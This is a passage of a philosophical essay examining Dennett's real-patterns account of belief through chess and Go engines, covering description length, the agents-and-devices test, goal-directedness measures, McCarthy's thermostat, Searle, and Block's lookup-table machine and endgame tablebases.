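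In this experiment, the description in terms of objects was longer than the rule but took less computation to use. The same is true of a description of an engine in terms of beliefs and goals, when the record of play is long enough that the training code is the shorter description. Dennett's argument for the intentional stance is therefore strongest if it concerns the best description available to a predictor with limited time. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life behaves like their simpler system, though they expect its gliders and other objects to play the same role.

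### Dependence on language and observer

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. An engine's goal takes a few bits to state in a language with a word for checkmate, and many more in one without chess terms. The 2,000-bit figure in the example holds only for a reader who knows chess well enough to work out the shortlist. Similarly, in data from Mészáros and colleagues, a transformer's move was among Stockfish's top three 79 per cent of the time. With 30 legal moves, that shortlist would save about 1.9 bits per move, but only for someone who already has Stockfish.

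The standard reply is that switching between general-purpose languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, because anyone can translate a program by attaching an interpreter, whose length does not depend on the data. If explaining chess took another 100,000 bits, the ascription in the example would still save 2.54 bits per move, but it would take about 40,000 moves instead of 790 to save more bits than it adds.

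This reply works for long records but is weak for short ones. Over 20 games, the choice of language can decide whether the ascription is a real pattern. A contrived language could even have a one-letter word for the entire record. Suñé and Martínez answer that the bias becomes negligible if a small enough universal computer can run the language. A simpler precaution when comparing two descriptions of an engine is to give both the same background, such as the rules of chess and a program that finds good moves, and to choose that background before looking at the games.

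Whether a pattern is noticed also depends on the observer. Dennett noted that nobody would notice the squares in a noisy frame rewritten as letters and digits, although the data would be the same. Strong chess players can remember a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while beginners find both equally hard. In such cases the pattern is there whether or not a particular person sees it. Gładziejewski accordingly separates the mathematical fact that data are compressible from an observer's choice of how much accuracy to give up for speed.

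A time limit blurs this separation, because what counts as structure now depends on the observer's computing power. But once someone fixes the limit and the language, the shortest description is no longer a matter of opinion. The dependence on the observer brings back part of Dennett's 1971 view, on which a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. "KataGo believes this group is alive" may therefore be part of the best description available to a person at the board but add nothing for someone running a copy of KataGo.

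### Later versions of the criterion

Later philosophers have mostly tried to make the criterion stricter. James Ladyman and Don Ross, whose 2007 definition Suñé and Martínez quote, require a real pattern to support predictions beyond the data already observed. It must also encode some data more economically than the bit map, and no simpler real pattern may do the same job. They measure economy by logical depth, the number of steps that the shortest program takes to produce its output. This measure matters for self-play engines because a short program can generate their games, but only in an enormous number of steps.

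Suñé and Martínez found a gap in the requirement that no simpler pattern do the same job. Their example is a data set that contains the same 600 megabytes of random digits twice. The first 200 megabytes are a real pattern in it because they occur twice. But if someone adds 200 megabytes of irrelevant digits to that pattern, the padded version also meets the requirement, because nothing shorter than 600 megabytes can reproduce the whole data set. Suñé and Martínez instead propose discarding a pattern if a simpler one already contains everything it reveals about the data. Applied to an engine, this would reject an ascription that adds an irrelevant dislike to "it wants to win and believes its group is alive", and keep the ascription without it.

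Suñé and Martínez's simplified version of Ladyman and Ross's definition replaces logical depth with Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. The change makes no difference in their example, but it does for an engine. Adding "it wants to win" to a program that already regenerates every game would hardly shorten the program. By this measure, the ascription might carry almost no information about the games in a long record, however useful it was to an opponent. For self-play engines, the definition has to keep some measure of computing time.

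Tyler Millhouse objects that compression leaves out interpretation. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice does not fit Dennett's picture of high-level models as compressed low-level data. A later summary, the Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns*, gives the example of neuroimaging, where scientists must interpret their data to produce a map of brain activity. Millhouse instead asks how short a program could carry out the interpretation. In the Game of Life, someone has to supply a key that specifies which glider streams stand for which chess moves. If that key were as long as the games, the chess would be in the key rather than the grid. An ordinary engine passes this test easily for its moves, because it reports them in standard notation.

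McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, rejects the attempt to separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data set is the sum of any pattern you choose and a remainder, and McAllister argues that something in the world must have caused each part. How well a pattern compresses the data also depends on the noise around it, which may have nothing to do with the pattern. Suppose an engine's operator makes it choose moves more randomly, so that the shortlist in the example is right only 30 per cent of the time. The saving falls from 2.54 bits per move to 0.22, although the network and the search evaluate positions exactly as before.

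This is a good reason not to use the number of bits saved to measure how firmly an engine believes something, but it does not show that every pattern is equally real in Dennett's sense. Even at 30 per cent, after about 9,000 moves the ascription has saved as many bits as it takes to state, whereas a random shortlist never does. McAllister would say, correctly, that the random shortlist and its errors also have causes, but nobody could make money by betting on that shortlist.

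### Mild realism about beliefs

Dennett called his position mild realism and placed it among the views of four other philosophers. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them. For a game-playing program, this requirement can be tested by looking inside its network. Donald Davidson thought that rival interpretations of a person report the same facts in different ways, like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thought that equally good interpretations could disagree even about what the person will do. Richard Rorty thought that the pattern exists only for those who see it. Dennett objected that this view leaves no difference between psychology and astrology, even though nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology's patterns. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether.

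Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, argues that science could not proceed without compression, since even Newton's laws are valuable because they compress the positions of the planets. This answers an objection open to Churchland, that someone who wants a complete and error-free account of the world may prefer the bit map, however long it takes. KataGo's code and parameters provide the complete account that Churchland hoped for and that does not exist for people, yet Go players still predict its moves by asking what it believes about a group.

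## Comparing the agent description with a purely reactive one

A belief ascription can shorten the record of play and still do no better than a description that mentions no goal. The rule that KataGo treats groups with four empty points in a row as alive saves about 7 bits for each attack where it predicts KataGo's reply. The instruction "when the opponent plays on one middle point, play on the other" is a device description, which maps inputs directly to outputs. It saves just as many bits and is at least as short. If these attacks are the only evidence, an observer has no reason to prefer the belief ascription.

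The two descriptions predict different moves when the opponent is also threatening a much larger group. An engine that wants to win should save the larger group and let the small one die, whereas the instruction has it answer the attack as usual. Suppose each description gives its predicted move a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally among the other 199 legal moves. Saving the larger group would then favour the agent description by about 3,800 to 1, and answering the attack would favour the instruction by the same odds. Adding "unless a larger group is in danger" would correct the instruction for this case, but each new kind of exception would need another clause, while the agent description would stay the same length.

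### The agents-and-devices test

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They treat a system as something that receives inputs $x$ and produces outputs $y$, and ask how probable each kind of description makes the outputs. Since nobody knows in advance which device or which goal fits best, they average over many of each:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} w_d\, d(y \mid x) \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_{u} w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

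Here $d(y \mid x)$ is the probability that device $d$ gives to the outputs, and $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ is the probability that they would come from an agent pursuing goal $u$. The weights $w$ express how plausible each device or goal is before any observation. If shorter descriptions get larger weights, the averages reward brevity much as the two-part code does. Assuming that agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

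$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its own last move and to what was in the next cell, which might be empty or hold a wall or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion different devices. The device average in effect learns by counting. If the triangle has been in a situation $n$ times and moved left $k$ of those times, the device average gives left a probability of $(k+1)/(n+4)$ next time.

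An agent wanted to reach one of the four balloons. With probability $1-\epsilon$ it made a move that lay on a shortest route, and otherwise it made one of the other moves. The researchers did not know the error rate $\epsilon$, so they averaged over every value from 0 to 1. For $T$ moves, of which $T^+$ were best moves, this gives

$$\pi_u = \left(\prod_{\text{best moves}} \frac{1}{b_k}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{other moves}} \frac{1}{4-b_k}\right)\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}$$

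where $b_k$ is the number of equally good moves at step $k$. If the triangle makes 25 moves without an error, and there is only one best move each time, the formula gives 1/26. Guessing at random would produce the same 25 moves less than once in a thousand trillion attempts.

### Results in the grid world

The table gives negative log likelihoods, which measure how badly a description predicts the moves, so lower is better. They use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. The odds come from the difference between the two values. For wall-following, the posterior printed in the paper does not match the likelihoods beside it, so the table uses the likelihoods.

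| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

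Listing the 66-step route move by move takes 91.5 units, or 1.39 per step, because each step has four options. The agent and reactive descriptions are both shorter than that, so both capture a real pattern in Dennett's sense. The agent description is favoured only because it is the shorter of the two. This case also shows that a system can look like an agent while pursuing its goal inefficiently.

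When the system moves at random, a plain list of its 100 moves takes 138.6 units, less than either description, so neither description captures a pattern. The odds favour a device only because the test allows just two options, agent or device. Anyone applying the test to an engine should therefore include the plain list as a third option.

The verdict also depends on which devices and goals are in the two sets. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, which one could attribute to the wall-follower. The devices also could not react to their location on the grid. A device that reacted to location would predict a single journey poorly, because almost every cell would be new to it. But if the triangle made the same journey many times, the device would learn the route and predict it as well as the agent description. An observer would then have to move the balloon or the starting point to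 tell the two descriptions apart. For the same reason, an observer should test an engine on positions that are new to it rather than on openings it plays in every game.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. Describing the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal fit this path poorly. That description scored 92.14 units, where lower is better, against 64.49 for a device, which made the odds about a trillion to 1 in favor of a device. The researchers then allowed the agent to change its goal, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The agent description's score fell to 30.30 units, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in favor of an agent.

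An observer who says that KataGo wants to capture a particular group must similarly allow for exceptions, because the engine will abandon the attack if it finds a better move elsewhere. The observer doesn't have to make this exception when saying that KataGo wants to win the game, since abandoning an attack can be part of trying to win.

### The claim about AlphaGo's policy network

Orseau and colleagues did not run their test on a game engine, but they argued that the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, strongly invites the intentional stance even without search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

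A system need not plan ahead to pass the test, which depends only on outputs. But the weights determine the probability of every move, while the goal yields no predictions until someone works out which moves win. Even a perfect player could often predict little from the goal. If 100 of the 200 legal moves keep a won game won, knowing that the network will choose one of them saves only one bit. In a lost position, every move is equally good by this standard, so the goal saves nothing.

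For a network trained only by self-play, the training code is a much shorter device description than the list of weights. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would be even shorter and would play perfectly, but it would never finish in practice.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises a definition of goal-directedness by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. For each candidate goal, Kosoy takes the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the system does, and subtracts the length of the goal's description. The system's score is the largest of these differences. This resembles the argument about AlphaGo, but the exhaustive search program achieves the goal of winning at least as well as any network. The difference for that goal is therefore no larger than the length of a short search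 routine, however many weights the network has. The weights can increase the difference only if slow programs are excluded.

An imitation network is a device description that runs fast enough to compete with the agent description. The small transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained predicted Stockfish 16's moves as accurately as Stockfish 17 did, though the two were tested on different positions. Stockfish 17 stands in here for the agent description, "it wants to win and plays well". If the two descriptions predict about equally well, the agent description is better only if it is shorter, and it is shorter only if Stockfish 17 itself is not counted in its length.

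### Charging for the planning

In the grid world, the researchers worked out the shortest routes beforehand and did not count them toward the length of the agent description. That length included 1.39 units for picking out one of four goals, plus further units for equally good moves and errors. The length of the device description had to include the units needed to learn every reaction.

Orseau and colleagues recognised the difficulty when they considered all possible programs as devices. One of these devices is a planner combined with a goal, and it makes the same predictions as the agent. If only a device's length counts against it, and the planner takes 10,000 bits to state, the agent description can never lead by more than about 10,000 bits, however long the record. A lead of that size would still make an agent almost certain, but all of it would come from leaving the planner's length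 out of the agent description.

Suppose next that devices also receive a penalty for computing time, while the agent description's planning still receives none. Anyone could then avoid the penalty by restating a device as an agent whose goal is to behave exactly like that device, and almost everything would look like an agent. To compensate, the paper suggests changing the weight of a goal of length $\ell(u)$ from $2^{-\ell(u)}$ to $2^{-2\ell(u)}$, which counts the goal's length twice. A 300-bit goal would count as 600 bits, and a 5,000-bit device restated as a goal would count as 10,000. The restatement would then give a lower total only if the penalty for the device's computing time exceeded 5,000 bits.

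This adjustment discourages disguises, but it does not measure how much planning a goal requires. "Win the game" and "fill the first empty point" are both short goals, so they receive similar penalties, although planning for the first takes vastly more computation. The experiments also did not test the adjustment.

For chess and Go, a fairer comparison would give both descriptions the same computing time per move and count the length of any program they use. With a limit of one second, the agent description could use whatever Stockfish finds in that time, and the device description could use any network that answers within it.

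### Measuring goal-directedness in trained policies

Later researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, without deciding whether it is an agent or a device. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, defined maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their model of an imperfect agent makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. For a single decision, it gives option $a$ in situation $s$ the probability

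$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a',s)}}$$

where $U$ is the expected value of the option for the goal, and $\beta$ is how closely the system follows the goal. MEG is the improvement over random guessing, using the $\beta$ that predicts best:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

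Here $n_t$ is the number of options at step $t$. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its MEG is 0.19. If it always does so, its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Random guessing takes as many bits as listing the moves, so MEG measures compression relative to the list. It does not show whether the goal predicts the moves better than a device description does. To test that, an observer could replace $1/n_t$ in the formula with the probability that the best device description assigns to the move.

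MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid of 4 by 10 squares where wind sometimes blew the system towards a cliff. With a single goal square, the best policy scored 37.8. When they widened the goal to three squares, the best policy's score fell to 16.8, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. A policy that sought the single square but often moved at random, with an error parameter of 0.1, scored only 2.4. Occasional blunders may therefore greatly lower an engine's MEG score, particularly if they are as likely to be serious as minor.

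Calculating MEG for a whole game requires working backwards from the final positions to find the value of every move. Full-sized chess and Go have too many positions for this, but computers have solved all chess endings with seven or fewer pieces, so an observer could start there. For other positions, a separate strong engine could estimate the values. KataGo's own value estimates would be a poor test of KataGo because they help determine its moves.

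To compute MEG, the observer must also be able to run different policies in the environment, which is easy in a board game once the observer has chosen an opponent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that every deterministic behaviour is optimal for some goal, so the observer should define the goal by the results of games and not by the moves. Two nearly identical engines can also get very different MEG scores if they open differently and reach different positions. Scoring both on the same set of positions would avoid this.

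Xu and Rivera tried to avoid calculating values for the system under test. They generated some policies by training on randomly chosen rewards and others by choosing actions at random, then trained a classifier to tell them apart. They defined a policy's goal-directedness as $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives that the policy came from a reward. In a simulated taxi with 500 states, the results were inconclusive. Policies produced by tree search, which ought to look strongly goal-directed, got less confident ratings than the policies that guided the search. When the researchers altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings hardly changed.

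Applying this to Go would require training many networks for different goals, such as winning, losing or occupying the corners. Because of the training time, this would be practical only with small networks or small boards. The comparison group would also need rule-following programs, since distinguishing KataGo from random play would establish very little.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked instead whether a system makes full use of the abilities it has. They defined

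$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score its abilities allow} - \text{random score}}$$

A weak system can therefore score 1 if it performs as well as its abilities allow. In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using unreliable measurements of the blocks' heights. The models often took too few measurements, although they estimated heights better when estimating was the whole task. Most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1.

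An observer could test how reliably a chess engine converts various winning endings and use this to predict its score in complete games. Suppose random play scores nothing and the engine's measured abilities predict that it will get 90 per cent of the points. If it gets 72 per cent, its goal-directedness is 72/90, or 0.8. Chess skill is hard to divide into subtasks that can be measured separately. Even if the engine's goal-directedness were 1, a description that doesn't mention goals might predict its moves equally well.

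Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, changed the environment to see what a language model was responding to. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it was responding to the goal and not to a particular layout. But when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key.

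This design would transfer well to board games. An observer could rotate a Go board, or swap the colours in a chess position and turn the board round, and check that the engine chooses the equivalent move. The counterpart of the useless key would be a pawn that the engine can capture only by giving up a win. The observer would also need to know the best moves, which are known for solved endings.

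### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, partly because goals can be specified more or less finely. A Go engine might want to win, or to win by as many points as possible, and most of its moves will fit both goals. An observer can test which goal fits better in positions where the safest winning move gives up points, but any set of positions will leave finer distinctions untested.

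They also object that these measures assume nothing else in the world is working for or against the system. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. This objection is weaker for chess and Go because the players take turns and see the whole board, so the best move against the best replies is well defined, even if nobody can compute it. But against a weak opponent, a trap may work better than the soundest move, so the observer has to specify what opponent the engine expects.

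Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since they call their own probability subjective. But once observers agree on the devices, goals and computing limits, the answer is no longer subjective, as with compression.

A bigger gap for this report is that the behavioural scores apply to goals but not beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists precise, measurable definitions of goals and beliefs among the things mathematicians could contribute. The agents-and-devices formula could be extended to beliefs, because its general version allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment. An observer could keep the goal of winning fixed and test whether the engine's replies to attacks better fit an agent that believes the group is alive or one that believes it is dead.

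## Does the test admit too much? Thermostats and lookup tables

Dennett's test depends on how well a belief ascription predicts behavior, so things that hardly anyone would call believers may pass it. A thermostat does so little that attributing beliefs to it sounds like a joke. A lookup table might do everything a believer does, but only by retrieving stored answers. If both pass, the fact that KataGo passes is less informative than it seemed.

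### The thermostat's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that thermostats have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he described one that turns the heating off when the room is a degree too warm, turns it on when the room is a degree too cold, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too hot, too cold or all right) and the goal that the room should be all right. On his account, it has no opinion about whether the heating is on or who won the Battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

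McCarthy admitted that this was partly a provocation and that the ascription brought only "modest intellectual benefit". One benefit is that it fits every thermostat, however the device measures temperature. It can also guide repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve. McCarthy also preferred to ascribe the fewest beliefs that account for the behaviour, which leaves a stone with none. He later wrote in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) that if we only had thermostats to think about, we would not bother with the concept of belief, just as we would not bother with the concept of number if we only had zero and one.

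The philosopher John Searle thought it absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. Searle admired McCarthy's courage in answering that it had three, and reported the answer as a favourite example of exaggerated claims for computers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued that we naturally describe tools as if they had purposes and perceptions of their own because they serve our purposes, but that such metaphors prove nothing.

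In his main argument, Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. The person writes answers as good as a native speaker's but understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. McCarthy replied that the set of rules understands Chinese, even if the person following it does not. Whoever is right, Searle's argument applies equally to thermostats, lookup tables and KataGo, so it can't help anyone who suspects that some of these machines have beliefs and others do not.

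Comparing descriptions does separate them. Orseau and colleagues placed the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Suppose the first takes 20 bits to state and the second 22. Since both predict the same behaviour, further observation won't change the first description's 2-bit advantage, which gives odds of 4 to 1 in its favour.

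The two descriptions agree because the thermostat has only one switch. If someone opens a window, a person who wanted a warm room might close it, but the thermostat can only turn on the heating, as the reactive rule also predicts. Attributing a goal to a system is more informative when the system can reach it in several ways. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* includes this idea in what it calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different things it senses. "It wants food" covers all these cases, while no single chemical explanation covers just these cases. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism already explains every case.

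### A chess engine's narrow world

Dennett agreed that three beliefs about a room were too many for a thermostat, which has no concept of heat. The same mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it believes something is too high or too low. Its state is about a particular boiler only because someone attached it to that boiler.

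He then imagined improving the device step by step. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it the room is cold, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses and buys its own fuel. With each addition, its states have more connections to each other and to the world, and it could be put to fewer other uses. In the end, only one interpretation of its states is practically possible, though others remain possible in principle. Dennett saw "no magic moment" at which the device begins to have real beliefs.

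A chess engine is hard to place on this scale because it has many states but very little contact with the world. Noughts and crosses shows what such contact can and cannot settle. Its nine squares can be numbered so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The game then amounts to taking turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first player to hold three that add up to 15 wins. A program for either game could play the other if someone relabelled its inputs and outputs, so nothing inside the program determines whether its states are about lines or sums.

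Chess has far more complicated rules, so any other task the engine could be connected to would need the same structure as chess. Its evaluation of king safety could not be used to control a train, for example. In this respect the engine is close to the enriched thermostat. But the engine receives the position through a single channel and cannot check it. If the operator enters a pawn on the wrong square, the engine plays from the wrong position. If two games are identical, which one the engine is playing depends entirely on which board someone has connected it to, just as what the thermostat controls depends on its connection to a boiler.

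An engine can therefore have many beliefs, but only on a few subjects. KataGo can reasonably be said to believe that a group is alive, because that belief concerns stones, moves and results. It can't reasonably be said to believe that its opponent is nervous, since nothing in its input could distinguish a nervous opponent from a calm one. We can also explain its play without attributing to it the belief that it is playing a game.

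The unity condition needs care here, because a single mechanism, the network and its search, produces all of an engine's moves. The same mechanism could play to lose if it had different parameters, so the goal of winning explains what the moves have in common in a way that a general account of the mechanism does not.

None of this answers Searle's objection that the device's state was never a belief in the first place. Dennett's improvements only narrow down what the state is about. Searle held that a programmed computer has no understanding at all, not even partial understanding, so on his view the improvements don't bring the device any closer to having beliefs.

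### A belief and a goal for every behaviour

We can invent beliefs for anything. Dennett remarked that we could treat the lectern at his lecture as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. He rejected the ascription because we already knew what the lectern would do and had chosen its beliefs to fit.

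McGregor and colleagues proved that the same trick works very generally. They consider any system that receives inputs and produces outputs. An observer ascribes to it an imagined environment, which responds to each output with a new input and sometimes registers a success that the system cannot detect. This environment represents both the system's beliefs about its surroundings and its desires, and need not resemble the real surroundings. The ascription is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the highest possible probability of at least one success in the imagined environment.

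The theorem states that for every deterministic behaviour, there is an imagined environment in which that behaviour is the only optimal one. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the behaviour destroys all hope of success. Take a chess program that always plays whichever legal move comes first in alphabetical order. We can ascribe to it these beliefs:

- Any legal position might come up.
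- Each time it plays the alphabetically first move, it has an even chance of success.
- If it ever plays another move, it can never succeed afterwards.

Over an endless series of games, a program that keeps to the alphabet is certain to succeed eventually. One that first departs from it on its tenth move has had only nine chances, so its probability of success is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{9} = \tfrac{511}{512}$$

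A later departure from alphabetical order is penalised less but is always penalised, so playing alphabetically is the only optimal behaviour. The program is therefore perfectly rational, given a bizarre view of the world.

Conversely, only deterministic behaviours can be uniquely optimal. If a program tosses a coin to choose between two moves, it would do at least as well by always choosing the better one, or by sticking to either one if they are equally good.

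Requiring the alphabetical program's beliefs to change sensibly as it receives new information does not exclude it. McGregor and colleagues proved that if an ascription is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible after the next input. The update follows Bayes' rule, but with the added assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose a first attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the system cannot tell whether it did, and a second attempt requires one action after a success and a different one after a failure. The system should act as though it had failed, because if it has already succeeded, it has nothing left to gain. The result does not extend to every system with limited memory, but it covers the alphabetical program, so we can go on ascribing to it the belief that its next move must follow the alphabet.

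Every deterministic system behaves consistently with some set of beliefs and goals, so this consistency is no evidence that a system has beliefs. McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and as a challenge to tests that try to recognise agents from their behaviour, such as the agents-and-devices comparison.

A test that compares the lengths of descriptions can meet this challenge. To describe the alphabetical program's beliefs, we had to state its rule and add what happens if it breaks the rule. "It plays the first legal move in alphabetical order" is shorter and predicts just as well. The same is true whenever someone uses this construction, because the imagined environment has to specify the whole behaviour. For KataGo, that would mean specifying its move in every position, which the description "it wants to win" does not do.

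McGregor and colleagues recognise that their framework doesn't capture Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the limits on a system's reasoning explain this difference. Their framework identifies which ascriptions are permissible, but not which are better.

They mention a second gap, which matters to anyone who ascribes a specific belief: their framework cannot distinguish beliefs that describe the same state of the world. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, though both beliefs describe the same state of the jar. Similarly, "this group is alive" and "White loses every attack on this group" may describe the same fact about a Go position. A player who never made a mistake would act on both, but if a player calculates slowly and sometimes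 makes mistakes, the delays and errors could show which one the player has grasped.

### A machine that only looks things up

Lookup tables are a harder case. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an hour's typed conversation with anyone. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. It repeats the search each time the person types another sentence, matching the whole conversation so far.

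The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He also concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what kind of processing produces it, a view called psychologism.

Block was writing about intelligence, and he thought other arguments had already refuted behaviourist accounts of belief. His example still threatens Dennett's account of belief. Anyone who knew Aunt Bertha could predict the machine's answers by ascribing her beliefs to it, as accurately as they could predict hers. If being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs, the machine has them.

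Block also gave an example from chess, which he had heard was a true story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and continues like this to the end. The grandmasters are playing each other through Jones, so each faces brilliant play even though Jones needs no understanding of chess.

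An observer who sees only one of the boards could successfully predict Jones's moves by attributing a grandmaster's beliefs and goals to him. But Jones has no moves to copy if the second grandmaster leaves, so we can expose him by applying Dennett's test in more situations. More situations would not expose Block's machine, because it has a sensible answer for every situation within its hour.

### Endgame tablebases

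Chess has real tables of this kind. An endgame tablebase records the result, with best play, of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. The widely used Syzygy tablebases take about 150 gigabytes for six pieces. The seven-piece set, finished in 2018, takes about 18 terabytes and covers some 424 trillion positions.

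A program builds a tablebase by working backwards. It first marks every checkmate, then every position in which a player can deliver one, then every position in which the opponent cannot avoid reaching one of those, and continues until it has found every forced win. The remaining positions are draws. During a game, the engine looks up each position it could move to and chooses a move that preserves the best available result.

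The engine still has to compare the results of its moves, so this is not strictly a lookup table, but someone could make those comparisons in advance and store the chosen moves instead. The files are also highly compressed. Eighteen terabytes comes to about a third of a bit per position, whereas distinguishing a win, a draw and a loss without compression would take about 1.6 bits. The compression therefore relies on many regularities in chess, though none of them involves a goal.

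Networks that play whole games cannot work as lookup tables. At 80 positions a game, the 10 million games that Ruoss and colleagues used for training contain at most 800 million positions, while chess has roughly $5 \times 10^{44}$. New games soon reach positions that appear in no earlier game. The small transformer trained on those 10 million games still matched Stockfish's move more than half the time, so it must have learned something that carries over from one position to another.

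Yet the tablebase does extremely well on Dennett's test. The description "It wants to win, and it knows the result of every position with up to seven pieces" takes a few hundred bits to state, while the table itself takes about 144 trillion. The description correctly predicts that the engine will never turn a won position into a draw or a loss, so there are no exceptions to list. For a neural network, the record would be longer because it would have to include the network's blunders.

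However, the ascription often lets a human observer predict the result without narrowing down the next move, because some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves and no human could find them. The program that generated the table is also a device description that is short but slow to run, like KataGo's training code. Neither qualification counts against the table in particular, because KataGo also finds moves that humans cannot.

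### Replies to the lookup table

The most natural reply is that such tables are too large to exist. Block considered a version of this objection that estimates there are $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences would then have $10^{1500}$ possibilities, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A table for all of chess would be much smaller, with about a three-thousandth of the Moon's mass if each position took one silicon atom. Go has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, vastly more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

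For whole games, the sizes support an inference that Dennett drew about brains. A brain is finite and compact but copes with an almost unlimited variety of situations, so it must use some general principles instead of storing every response. The same goes for any engine that fits on a computer and plays full games well. This is a good reason to think that KataGo does not work like Block's machine, but it does not show that a table would lack beliefs if one existed. Block replied that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. For chess endings with seven pieces, such tables already exist.

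According to a footnote in Block's paper, Dennett once responded to Block by changing the test. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block asked whether "averts" meant avoiding the explosion altogether or only postponing it for long enough. A sufficiently ingenious table may pass if postponing is enough, but humans may fail if a system must avoid the explosion altogether.

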